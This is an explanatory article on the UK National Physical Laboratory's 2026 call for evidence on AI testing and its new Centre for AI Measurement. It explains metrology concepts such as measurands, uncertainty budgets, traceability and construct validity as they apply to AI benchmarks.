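# The UK National Physical Laboratory's 2026 call for evidence on AI testing

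## The call for evidence and the centre that issued it

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national metrology institute, keeps the country's measurement standards. Laboratories and firms can trace the accuracy of their scales, clocks and thermometers back to these standards. In September 2026, NPL issued a call for evidence on testing artificial intelligence (AI). Public bodies use such calls to gather information from anyone who knows about a subject before they make decisions. NPL asked what people cannot yet test well in AI systems, what stands in their way, and where public support would help. The answers will help its new Centre for AI Measurement decide which testing problems to take up first.

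Organisations already rely on AI systems whose performance they cannot easily check. According to the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the 2025 plan of the same name, AI assists with one third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. A hospital considering such a tool can ask the supplier for test results. But the supplier may have tested it on images from other machines and a different mix of patients, so the hospital has to judge how well the results apply to its own machines and patients.

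### What NPL asked

NPL opened the call in early September and closed it at 23:59 on 9 October. The details of the questionnaire come from *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, an 18 September blog post by Tom Crick (2026), a professor who writes on digital policy. Crick was urging readers to respond, so the post covers the purpose of the call and the people NPL hoped to reach in more detail than the wording of each question.

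NPL asked every respondent about capability gaps (things people need to test but currently can't), the barriers to closing those gaps, and where public support would add value. Questions about the respondent's own organisation and its needs were optional. That seems sensible, because a firm may be willing to report that nobody in its industry can test a certain kind of system properly, but much less willing to disclose that it has bought one.

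The invitation went to assurance providers, system developers, organisations that buy or deploy AI, researchers, regulators and standards bodies. Buyers may be the most informative of these groups, because they face a problem that developers often don't see. A test can show how a system performed on a given dataset, but Crick points out that the buyer also needs to know the test conditions, the uncertainty in the result and how far the result applies to the buyer's own setting. Two organisations can run the same system on different data, in different workflows and with different amounts of human checking, so one set of test results will not serve both equally well.

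Crick noticed that the form's list of sectors had no separate entry for the creative industries, media, sport, or culture and heritage, so people from those fields had to select "Other" and explain. Crick encouraged them to do so. Crick also advised any respondent whose choice of an AI system depends on a property they cannot check to tell NPL at what point their evidence is no longer sufficient, and how that affects the people who rely on the choice.

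NPL limited the call to what Crick calls the technical foundations of assurance, meaning methods, measures, tools and testing infrastructure. It acknowledged that governance and regulation also matter but did not make them the subject. This focus fits NPL's strengths in data quality, uncertainty and traceability, as well as a wider division of labour. The trade body techUK, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), described NPL and the government's AI Security Institute as anchoring the work on innovation and measurement, while a separate consortium under BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, deals with the professional standing of the people who do the checking.

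Technical and non-technical questions about AI testing partly overlap. Only a hospital and its regulator can decide how many errors the hospital should tolerate, but a laboratory needs their answer before it can design a good test, because telling a 1% error rate from a 2% one takes far more test cases than telling 1% from 20%. So even a strictly technical call for evidence probably drew some answers about who should set the thresholds.

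### The vocabulary, on a pair of scales

Metrology is the science of measurement, and NPL has practised it since 1900. People often confuse it with weather forecasting (techUK, 2025). Most metrology terms are easier to learn using a shop scale as the example than an AI model.

The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine, defined precisely enough that two laboratories would measure the same thing. For example, a café checking the weight of the coffee it buys in bags labelled 250 grams must first decide whether to include the bag, and whether to weigh the beans as they arrived or after a week in a damp storeroom. Until it decides, two careful people with perfect scales can get different answers and both be right. For an AI tool that summarises patients' notes, "accuracy" is not yet a measurand, because one laboratory might count the summaries that contain any error,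 and another only the errors that remain after a doctor has read the draft.

Now the scale shows 250.4 grams. If it is accurate to within 0.6 grams either way, the true weight is between 249.8 and 251.0 grams. That range is the measurement uncertainty. It matters here because the bag could be slightly short, even though the reading alone suggests it is full.

Test scores for AI systems need the same treatment. Suppose a tool gets 182 of 200 test cases right, a score of 91%. Another 200 similar cases would probably produce a somewhat different score. The standard approximation for a proportion, 1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 200), gives a 95% range of about four percentage points on either side, so a buyer who requires 90% cannot tell from this test whether the tool meets the requirement. This range accounts only for chance in the choice of cases, not for any mistakes in the answer key or any difference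 in kind between the test cases and the buyer's.

Traceability is an unbroken, documented chain of comparisons from a result to an agreed reference. For example, a technician checks a café's scale against a set of weights, a calibration laboratory checks those weights against better ones, and another laboratory compares the better ones with a national standard, which is based on the international definition of the kilogram. At each step, someone records the result and its uncertainty. NPL's *National metrology institutes in artificial intelligence machine learning* argues that institutes like NPL could apply the same discipline throughout the life of an AI system, so that developers and users can quantify their confidence in its data and algorithms. However, the chain needs an agreed reference, and AI testing has no generally agreed equivalent of the kilogram.

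Repeatability is whether the same team gets the same result when it measures again, and reproducibility is whether a different team does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Construct validity is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Bathroom scales give a repeatable, reproducible and traceable measure of weight, but they would be a poor test of fitness. Similarly, a benchmark can give every laboratory the same score even though that score has little to do with the ability the benchmark is named after.

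The three words in the title of the call also need defining. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for the British public sector, uses "testing" for checks on the whole system, with its user interfaces, data flows and links to other software, and "evaluation" for checks on the AI model inside. The framework also distinguishes the terms by purpose. Testing generates evidence, evaluation interprets it in context, and assurance gives people confidence in the system. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a blog post from the government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), follows the same sequence through every phase of a project, from planning to monitoring after launch.

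The two distinctions don't quite match, since one can test a model and evaluate a whole system. The second is more useful. The café is testing when it weighs fifty bags and writes down the readings, and evaluating when it judges whether those readings are good enough, given the label and the price. Assurance includes both, along with telling somebody else the result, such as a customer who will never see the scale and has to rely on an inspector's certificate.

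Official bodies use "assurance" in different senses. The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses it to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. When NPL announced the Centre, it described assurance as identifying and mitigating risks before they affect businesses or the public, which would also include repairing a faulty system. The roadmap's narrower sense suits a measurement institute better, because the institute's job is to measure and report a fault, whether or not anyone then fixes it.

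### NPL's own interest

NPL has published a Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence, tests biometric systems, and is a founding partner of the AI Standards Hub, which works on international standards for AI. NPL's *Getting the measure of AI* recommends that the field move from measuring models towards measuring real-world effects, and that people keep checking systems after adopting them, both of which are harder and more expensive than running a benchmark once.

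The main argument for giving such work to a metrology institute is independence. NPL argues in its paper on metrology institutes that they can work with competing companies without self-interest affecting the output. Peter Thompson, NPL's chief executive, promised at the announcement that the Centre would be "an independent national resource".

A job advertisement from May complicates this a little. NPL's *AI Strategic Business Development Manager* (2026) sought someone to develop repeatable AI assurance services that could become long-term sources of revenue. Its measures of success included more income from AI testing work and recognition of NPL as a central pillar of the country's assurance system. This is not improper, since measurement institutes charge for calibrations, and NPL has no AI product of its own to protect, so it avoids the conflict of interest that people would worry about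 most. But some of the firms that NPL asked for evidence sell AI testing themselves, and they might wonder whether they would be briefing a future competitor by describing the most valuable unsolved problem in their market.

### From the roadmap to a contract

The Centre has its origins in the roadmap for third-party AI assurance that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published on 3 September 2025. Third-party assurance firms check AI systems they neither built nor use. DSIT counted more than 524 companies in the whole UK AI assurance market and estimated their gross value added, a measure of contribution to the economy, at £1.01 billion in 2024. It thought the figure could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the wider adoption of AI came down. DSIT reasoned that businesses will buy more AI once somebody credible has checked it.

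DSIT made four commitments to address weaknesses it saw in the AI assurance market, one each for quality, skills, access to information and innovation. It would convene a consortium to work towards a recognised AI assurance profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics. With the consortium, it would draw up a framework of the skills that assurance work requires and map the information that providers need from the companies whose systems they check. It would also set up an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund.

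DSIT also considered quality marks for particular assurance processes, such as a bias audit, and formal accreditation for the firms that carry them out. It left both for later because it concluded that the market was too young for either to deliver its full benefit. This was partly because good practice, and the technical standards that record it, were still emerging, so certification might suggest a consensus that did not exist. That reasoning makes a strong case for measurement research, since a certificate is meant to show that somebody followed the accepted method, and much of AI testing has no accepted method. But DSIT did not draw that conclusion in the roadmap, which mentioned neither NPL nor a measurement centre.

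The Fund was intended for new testing methods. It would support novel ways to find and deal with the risks of "high-capability AI systems", and the government added in a statement to the UK Parliament that the Fund would focus on the eight sectors of its industrial strategy. DSIT justified the use of public money by saying that market incentives to invest in new assurance methods were weak, that assurance firms could see little of how developers build their systems, and that the UK had few places where the firms and developers could do research together. DSIT's earlier scheme of this kind, the Fairness Innovation Challenge of 2024, had awarded a little over £500,000 to four teams working on bias audits, so the Fund would be about twenty times as large. DSIT said that the Fund's first round would open for applications in spring 2026.

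In a public procurement notice on 7 January 2026, DSIT said it had decided to award a contract for a Centre for AI Measurement to NPL Management Limited, the company that runs the laboratory. The parties could not sign until a standstill period ended on 16 January. They signed on 21 January, and the government announced the Centre on 29 January. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, presented the Centre as a way to help organisations find and reduce risks early and so speed up the adoption of AI.

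### What the contract requires

The terms are in DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice of 12 February. The contract is worth £10.5 million before VAT, or £12.6 million with it, and runs for four years from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2030. That works out at a little over £2.6 million a year before tax. NPL has four tasks:

- to set up a centre of excellence that speeds up the creation of new tools for testing and evaluating AI systems;
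- to carry out research and development on good practice, evaluation and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable AI systems;
- to help industry develop, validate and verify new assurance products and services;
- to coordinate the sharing of knowledge among assurance firms, measurement scientists and international partners.

DSIT awarded the contract without a competition. UK procurement rules allow this where only one supplier can do the work for technical reasons, and DSIT gave that ground in a notice before signing, citing an absence of competition and a lack of reasonable alternatives. This is easy to accept for some of the work, because the UK has only one national metrology institute. It is less obvious for the third and fourth tasks, because other organisations also help firms to develop products and bring people in a sector together. DSIT did not explain in the notices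 which alternatives it had considered. It may have judged that splitting the programme would defeat its purpose.

NPL has modest performance targets and reports on them every twelve months. Each year it must produce at least three research outputs and hold at least three events or other external engagements. In total, it must also run at least three collaborative research projects or industry events, as well as training or outreach events for schools, small firms or communities. The minimum number of training or outreach events could be three or four, because the notice's wording is "must exceed 3 or more".

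These targets are minimums that NPL will presumably exceed, but they measure only activity. A centre could meet every one even if nobody adopted its methods, or if it spent four years on problems of little interest to the people who use AI. The published targets don't cover whether a new test gives the same result in two laboratories, or whether any buyer relied on it. The call for evidence therefore matters, because the Centre needs something other than the targets to direct it towards the most useful problems, and the answers are one of the few outside influences on that choice that NPL has invited.

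The contract and the call also differ somewhat over which AI systems matter. DSIT asked for research focused on highly capable systems, and in the roadmap it linked the need for new assurance methods to AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. NPL put its questions to anyone who builds, buys or regulates AI, and a museum or a small manufacturer may be worried about a much simpler problem, such as an image classifier that works in one building but not in the next. Such problems may also be easier to turn into a proper measurement. The kind of centre this becomes will depend largely on how NPL weighs common, tractable problems against rarer, harder ones at the frontier.

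### Whether the contract and the Fund are the same money

The contract is worth £10.5 million and the Fund £11 million. The amounts are close, so the contract money may come from the Fund, but this is unclear from official statements.

NPL and Crick both described the Centre as part of the Fund. NPL called it "a cornerstone of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund" and said it would deliver on the Fund's objectives. *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*, a report on the technology news site ITPro, describes the Centre as backed by £10.5 million in government funding, which does not settle whether it is part of the Fund.

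The government's own wording suggests otherwise, or at least distinguishes the Fund from the Centre. In the progress report on its action plan, published the same day as NPL's announcement, the UK Government listed the £11 million Fund and the new Centre as separate items and repeated that the Fund's first round would open in spring 2026. In March, Narayan (2026) again named them as two distinct steps in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question about consumer protection. DSIT's notices for the contract do not mention the Fund.

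Both readings have a difficulty. If the contract is paid for from the Fund, only about £500,000 before VAT is left for everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with repeated promises of a funding round for novel assurance methods. With VAT, the contract would cost more than the whole Fund. If the money is separate, the government has committed £21.5 million before tax, and it is odd that no minister claimed the larger figure. NPL's word "cornerstone" could describe a shared purpose as easily as a shared budget, so it is consistent with either reading.

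It is also unclear whether the funding round ever opened. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), a policy database entry from July 2026, after spring had ended, describes the Fund as active and lists research, pilot projects and prototypes among the things it will fund, but gives no opening date, call for applications or award. This matters for NPL's third question. If someone tells NPL that small firms need grants to try out new tests, the government may already have budgeted £11 million for such grants, or it may have spent almost all of that money on the Centre.

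### The launch, and the wait for an answer

NPL scheduled the Centre's formal launch for after the call had closed. According to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, published before the event, the launch was to take place on the afternoon of 10 November at the laboratory's site in Teddington, south-west London, and all places were already taken. The Centre will work on the measurement science behind AI testing, support companies that are developing and trying out assurance methods in real settings, and improve coordination across the field. The second and third of these areas correspond closely to the last two tasks in the contract. In the first, NPL promised methods for defining what a test measures and for quantifying the uncertainty, which correspond to the measurand and the uncertainty in the example of the café's scale.

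The most specific items on the agenda were two short talks by NPL scientists. James Adams, who works on the testing of facial recognition for the police, was to speak on "From frameworks to protocols: Bridging the AI measurement gap". Paul Duncan, whose field is data quality and uncertainty, was to follow with "AI measurement protocols in action". The titles suggest that NPL sees its contribution as turning frameworks into protocols. A framework in this field is usually a set of principles and qualities to consider, such as fairness or robustness, while a protocol is a procedure that another laboratory could carry out. In the café, staff following a framework would try to weigh the coffee accurately and fairly, while staff following a protocol would zero the scale, take the beans out of the bag, weigh them ten times and report the average with its spread. AI already has plenty of frameworks,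 but a tester can follow one conscientiously and still produce a figure that nobody else can check.

The rest of the afternoon included a session on the Centre's mission, scope and strategy, a panel on measurement science, and another on shared priorities with speakers from the testing firm Advai, the consultancy Frontier Economics, the Tony Blair Institute and techUK. NPL also planned to introduce an initial programme of work and explain how organisations could apply for support in future. The call closed only 32 days before this event, and the contract had been running since April. Unless NPL read the responses very quickly, it had probably settled much of the initial programme before considering them. In that case, the evidence will have more effect on later work.

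The call's effect is hard to judge from outside. A general search on 6 December 2026, eight weeks after the call closed, found no summary of the responses or list of priorities, though NPL may have published something the search missed. Eight weeks is also a short time for a laboratory to read and sort answers from several sectors.

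## What it would take to measure an AI system

To produce a measurement that other people can rely on, a metrologist defines the quantity to be measured, chooses a procedure, estimates the uncertainty, links the result to a reference and compares it with other laboratories' results. A café weighing a bag of coffee only has to read the scale, because other people did nearly all of this work long ago. Someone testing an AI system has to do most of it from scratch, and for some qualities it is unclear whether anyone can complete the steps.

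### Defining the measurand

JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, defines a measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". (JCGM is the joint committee that keeps the vocabulary.) The word "intended" matters because a laboratory can measure one thing while meaning to measure another. For example, an engineer may want the length of a steel rod at 20 °C but measure it in a room at 23 °C. The reading is slightly too long, but the engineer knows how much steel expands and can correct for it.

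AI testers often have no way to correct for differences between the conditions in which a system was tested and those in which it will be used. For example, nobody knows how to convert a supplier's error rate on X-rays from elsewhere into the rate a hospital should expect on its own.

Even a plain benchmark score can be used to measure two different quantities. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US metrology institute NIST. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The choice between them can change whether one model appears better than another. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of the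 22 language models tested differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Chip makers have a version of this problem with the width of a line etched in silicon, which could mean the width at the top, the width at the bottom or some average. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on chip metrology, points out that such a loose definition admits a range of correct values. Laboratories can then each honestly state a small uncertainty and still get results that differ by far more than those uncertainties suggest.

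A measurand also has to be a quantity, and the raw output of many AI systems isn't one. A classifier that reads brain scans gives an answer such as "healthy" or "Alzheimer's", which is a category with no size. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) point out in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* that neither the vocabulary nor the standard guide to measurement uncertainty explains how to state the uncertainty of a category. They propose giving each possible category a probability and summarising how spread out the probabilities are. This gap in the guidance matters mostly to a doctor interpreting a single patient's result, because the share of scans a classifier gets right is a quantity.

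Testers often have a person or another model grade answers from 1 to 5. These grades give an order but no unit, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Metrologists disagree about whether order alone makes something a quantity. Those drafting the next edition of the international vocabulary of metrology reconsidered the question and, according to BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, decided to keep treating ordered properties as quantities.

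### Concepts that people dispute

"Reasoning" and "fairness" are much harder to define than the share of correct answers. In *Position* (2025), a paper written mostly at Microsoft Research, Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue that such concepts are abstract, so nobody can observe them directly, and contested, so people may use the same word to mean different things. The Royal Statistical Society also describes fairness as difficult to define in its 2024 *Post-Election Briefing* to the new UK government. Political scientists have long had this trouble with "democracy" and "ideology". Wallach and colleagues conclude that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem and that testers should borrow social scientists' methods.

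Under the recommended method, a tester first narrows everything people might mean by a word to an explicit definition, and only then builds an instrument, such as a scoring rule, to take measurements. The main example is text that demeans social groups. A tester might define it by a list of patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease, and count how often each one appears. People don't need to know anything about software to dispute such a list. Disabled people, for example, might object that it leaves out calling them "inspirational".

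Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend not to define what they are measuring. The makers of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, had problem-solving ability in mind, while the makers of FrontierMath were thinking of AI's potential contribution to mathematical research. Both sets of scores are treated as measurements of mathematical reasoning. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that physical metrology should cover signals from the hardware, such as the amount of computation, while something closer to psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, should cover behaviour such as scheming. On that view, much of what people want to know about AI falls outside a metrology institute's traditional work.

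Metrologists reply that a procedure can itself define the measurand. They have used this approach for decades for properties that have no other workable definition. The acidity scale, pH, has a thermodynamic definition, but no thermodynamically valid method can measure the quantity in it, so chemists agreed on a particular electrical cell and calculation. Agreed methods also define crude fibre in food and the impact toughness of steel. The international standard for such cases requires the procedure to be documented and widely accepted, and allows comparisons only between results from the same procedure.

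The international committee for measurement in chemistry and biology (CCQM, 2019) accepts a procedure of this kind only if there is international agreement on the method, the reference stays stable over time, and the method sits at the top of a chain of calibrations. It accepted pH but rejected the moisture content of grain, because each country has its own way of drying grain in an oven and the results vary widely. It also rejected the protein content of blood as measured by certain test kits, because the kits disagree.

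On these terms a committee could make "reasoning" a measurand fairly quickly. It would publish 500 questions, the exact instructions to the model and a scoring rule, and define reasoning as the score. Laboratories would then mean the same thing by the word, but the score might have little to do with reasoning. Chemists have had the same problem with protein in food. The usual test, the Kjeldahl method, measures nitrogen and multiplies it by a conversion factor that depends on the type of food. CCQM decided that "protein content" did not qualify as a measurand here and recommended a narrower one, the amount of nitrogen. In 2008, investigators found that Chinese suppliers had been adding melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, to watered-down milk so that it would pass protein tests. The tests measured nitrogen correctly but did not distinguish melamine from protein, and the milk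 poisoned many infants.

A developer who trains a model on questions much like the 500 in the test is doing something similar, often unintentionally. The score rises and every laboratory can reproduce it, but the model may reason no better than before. The metrologists' reply therefore secures comparability but not construct validity. If the committee followed CCQM's example, it would call its measurand "score on this procedure, version 1" and leave the word "reasoning" to anyone who could show that the score tracks reasoning.

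There are established ways to try to show that a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of benchmarks, lists several, including checking content validity, which is whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability being tested. Another approach is to compare scores across tests. If MATH, FrontierMath and other mathematics benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, then models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity), and the scores should correlate less with scores on tests of unrelated skills (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) turns this into a statistical model in which the benchmarks for one ability share a common signal and each also has its own errors. Discriminant validity may be harder to show, because a stronger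 model tends to be better at nearly everything. Wallach and colleagues mention a more awkward finding, that some scores for mathematical reasoning rise and fall with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data.

For a buyer, the most useful evidence is usually predictive validity, which is whether the score predicts something outside the test. A hospital doesn't need a theory of clinical reasoning if tools with higher scores reliably make fewer mistakes on its wards. Checking this requires scores that are comparable from year to year, so the metrologists' fixed procedure is useful even though it cannot establish what the scores measure.

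### Choosing a procedure, and NPL's report MS 62

A written measurement procedure can state a target uncertainty, as JCGM notes, so that the operator knows when a measurement is good enough. An equivalent document for an AI system would also specify the version of the model, the wording of the instructions, any tools the model may use, the number of attempts, and who or what grades the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement of draft guidance from early 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government testing bodies, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, with advice on running and debugging an evaluation and tracking its results.

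NPL had published its own guidance in March 2025, eighteen months before the call for evidence. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025, report MS 62) is for people who design and develop AI systems, and focuses on classification models, which sort things into categories.

The report divides testing into phases. The tester starts with the data, checking that values have the right format and fall within the expected range, that few are missing, and that no category is badly under-represented. The report's running example is a classifier that sorts brain scans into healthy, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's. People rarely have a brain scan without a reason, so such a dataset may contain far too few healthy brains. Next the tester asks whether there was enough training data for a model of that complexity and whether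 the developer chose the model and its settings sensibly. In the test phase, the tester runs the model on cases that the developer kept out of training and measures what share it gets right overall (accuracy), what share of its positive results are correct (precision) and what share of the real positives it finds (recall). Automated checks run alongside, including regression tests, which show whether an update has broken something that used to work.

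Adel and colleagues treat data quality, performance and a statement of the model's own uncertainty as essential for nearly every system. The usual check on stated uncertainty is calibration. Of the scans to which a well-calibrated classifier gives an 80% chance of Alzheimer's, about 80% should turn out to be Alzheimer's. They then list further characteristics of trustworthiness that matter more in some uses than in others:

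- adaptability, which the tester can check by training a model on one dataset and testing it on a somewhat different one;
- bias, for which the report offers more than one measure;
- explainability, for which it says no agreed measure exists, because one clinician may find an explanation sound and another may find the same explanation unacceptable.

Measures of bias quickly bring contested concepts into a technical report. Demographic parity, for example, requires a school admissions model to accept boys and girls at equal rates. Suppose 60 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls meet the entry standard, and the model admits exactly those children. It has made no mistakes, but it fails demographic parity. Whether it is unfair depends on what the school is for and how the children came to differ, which more careful measurement cannot settle.

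The report's main argument is that a test should suit the system's use. A clinic may need a level of accuracy that would be wasteful elsewhere, and the clinician should specify that level. A classifier trained on scans from one part of the world may need adjusting before doctors use it in another. Patients may need a different explanation from the one given to doctors, who can follow some statistics. Adel and colleagues therefore recommend that every evaluation report begin with the purpose of the system and of the evaluation, before giving results. NIST (2026) took a similar approach in August with TEVV-Athlon, a testing framework that users can adapt to their own application.

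This is good advice for a hospital, but the more closely each hospital fits the test to its own wards, the less useful its result is to other hospitals. A method-defined measurand requires everyone to follow the same procedure. A small common test plus a local one for each site would probably serve most buyers better than either alone, and the Centre could reasonably work on the common test.

One example in MS 62 is weaker than the rest. In a bank's records, women made up 56% of the customers who left. To find out whether this was a quirk of the data, the team trained a generative model on the records and used it to generate synthetic customers. Women made up 57% of the synthetic customers who left, and the team took this as confirming the trend. But a model trained on the records will reproduce their quirks too, so the agreement is not independent evidence. Adel and colleagues also suggest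 collecting more real data, from other banks or other periods, which would be a proper check.

### Estimating the uncertainty

Metrologists usually draw up an uncertainty budget, in which they list each source of doubt in a result, express its size as a standard deviation, and combine the standard deviations. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026), a chapter for engineers, presents this as one of the standard methods. If the sources are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations, so the largest source tends to dominate.

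One source of uncertainty in an AI test is which questions the tester happened to pick. This produced the margin of four points either side of the score for 182 right answers out of 200. When a system gets a proportion p of n questions right, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it next to every score. If a system gets 85% of 500 questions right, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500), or 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% range is about 82% to 88%.

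Now suppose the tester rewords the instructions in several ways, and the scores for the different wordings have a standard deviation of 3 points. That figure is also invented, although experiments have shown that repeated tests of one system can give different results. For a test that used a single wording, the combined uncertainty is √(1.6² + 3²), or 3.4 points, and the 95% range widens to about 78–92%. Because this range extends below 80%, a buyer who requires that score could no longer be confident that the system meets the requirement.

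The budget also shows where extra effort would help:

| Test | Answers to grade | From choice of questions | From wording | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, one wording | 500 | 1.6 points | 3.0 points | 3.4 points |
| 5,000 questions, one wording | 5,000 | 0.5 points | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 500 questions, ten wordings | 5,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points | 1.9 points |

Asking ten times as many questions barely improves the result, because the wording still contributes 3 points of uncertainty. Spreading the same 5,000 answers over ten wordings cuts the uncertainty almost in half.

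Whether the wording belongs in the uncertainty budget depends on the measurand. The 3 points have to stay in if doctors will type their own instructions, but not if the hospital's software will always send the tested ones. The 1.6 points also depend on the measurand, since they apply to generalized accuracy. Somebody who cares only about these 500 questions has not sampled anything, and NIST found that the simple method then gives a range that is too wide.

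A buyer choosing between two systems can compare them more precisely by giving both the same questions. If each score has a standard error of 1.6 points and the buyer treats the scores as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.3 points. But systems tend to do badly on the same questions. If their question-by-question scores have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula for paired tests reduces the standard error of the difference to 1.6 points without requiring more questions.

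The simple formula breaks down when there are few questions. If a system gets 20 out of 20 right, p is 1 and the standard error is zero, which implies that the system is certainly perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, a paper about small benchmarks, checked how often the usual 95% intervals contained the true value in simulated tests. With 100 questions they did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The paper recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an old formula that behaves better near 0% and 100%. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%, which seems reasonable for so few questions. The choice of interval matters for specialised tests because they are expensive to write and often have only tens or hundreds of questions.

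A calculation that treats every question as independent can understate the standard error when questions come in groups. A system that misunderstands a passage of text will probably get several questions about it wrong, so ten questions on one passage carry less information than ten questions on ten passages. In Miller's largest example, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error was three times as large once the calculation allowed for the grouping.

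*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect with a small mathematics model and a benchmark that generates many variants of each school problem from a template. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points on 100 problems from only 10 templates. The usual 95% range was about equally wide in both cases, and with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

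The textbook correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m−1)ρ), where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Qiu found a ρ of about 0.74 for the templates. If the 500 questions in the example above came in groups of ten with the same correlation, the 1.6 points would become 4.4. For a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, ρ was typically only about 0.03, and the same calculation gives 1.8. A tester therefore has to estimate ρ, but a test with very few groups provides too little information to do so. Qiu got much better ranges by using a correlation estimated from earlier results on other questions.

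If the answer key is faulty, more questions from the same source will only give a more precise wrong score.

### Finding a reference

A chain of calibrations has to end at a reference. CCQM wants one that is reproducible over time and doesn't depend on a particular material, and most AI benchmarks would fail on both counts. Their questions end up in training data, and models improve until nearly all of them score close to the maximum. The systems under test also change. The Royal Statistical Society complained in its briefing that much evaluation consists of one-off checks before release, although some AI tools keep changing afterwards.

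Some AI systems can be tested against a reference that has nothing to do with AI. If a tool reads heart traces or counts pollen grains, a laboratory can establish the right answers independently and give each an uncertainty. Similarly, a facial recognition tester can record in advance whether two photographs show the same person. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* proposes benchmark datasets built from calibrated measurements, and building them is probably how a metrology institute can contribute most and soonest. These datasets will not help test a chatbot's reasoning, because no instrument supplies the right answers for it.

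For such qualities, one candidate is a set of questions that the testers keep secret. NIST (2026) described this approach in its July road map for AI Technology Evaluation, a programme in which organisations contribute unpublished datasets and developers submit models for testing on them. NIST plans to publish each score with a measure of uncertainty. The programme is small so far, having started with three tests and results from one model. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key, and it does not stop the questions from becoming too easy as models improve.

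A laboratory could also store an exact copy of a model whose developer has released the files, and every tester would run that copy before testing anything else. An unexpected score would reveal a fault in the tester's setup. This would be cheap, and the copy would never wear out. But it would check the procedure only at that model's level of ability, which after a year or two might be far below that of the systems people were buying.

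The remaining option is to replace the reference regularly and measure the overlap. Before metrologists redefined the kilogram in 2019, they tied the new definition to the old metal cylinder by careful measurement, so nobody's scale had to change. An AI testing body could give the same models both the old questions and the new ones, and use the results to put the two sets on one scale. The statistical models in the NIST report would help, because they estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system. Relying on judgement instead would be risky, since the report found that the difficulty question writers had assigned was only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. Each replacement would add some uncertainty, and after many of them the results might be too uncertain to compare across a decade, though most buyers would probably accept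 comparisons across two years.

It is less certain that a metrology institute could work quickly enough. NPL acknowledges in its paper on metrology institutes that scientific thoroughness can make rapid development difficult, and that most institutes would need partners to study AI's effects on people and organisations.

### Comparing laboratories

National laboratories check one another by measuring the same object and seeing whether their results agree within their stated uncertainties. Agreement only rules out errors larger than the uncertainty of the comparison itself. *Discovery and rectification of an error in high resistance traceability at NPL* (2025), for example, describes how NPL's measurements of very large electrical resistances had gone slightly wrong. NPL claimed that it could measure such resistances to within about 1.6 parts per million. It had taken part in a European comparison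 in 2006, but that comparison could not have resolved a discrepancy much smaller than 4 parts per million, so it would have missed the error even if everything had gone well.

Two laboratories can hold identical copies of an AI model if the developer releases the files, whereas a resistor can drift while a courier carries it between countries. But if both laboratories also use the same questions, answer key and software, their results will agree closely whether or not the answers are right.

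The closest thing to such a comparison so far is a series of joint exercises by the international network that wrote the best practice document. In the pilot, whose findings NIST published, members ran one model on two different testing platforms and discussed how differences in method affected the results. A later exercise covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that, for the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, members tested two models as agents in nine languages and had two other models judge their behaviour. The members said they were more interested in learning how to run such tests than in the scores. That was sensible for a first attempt, but it doesn't show how closely two government laboratories would agree if each had to state an uncertainty in advance. *Who Can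 Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a review from November, counted three published exercises by the network and found none later than July 2025.

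## Experiments on how reliable AI tests are

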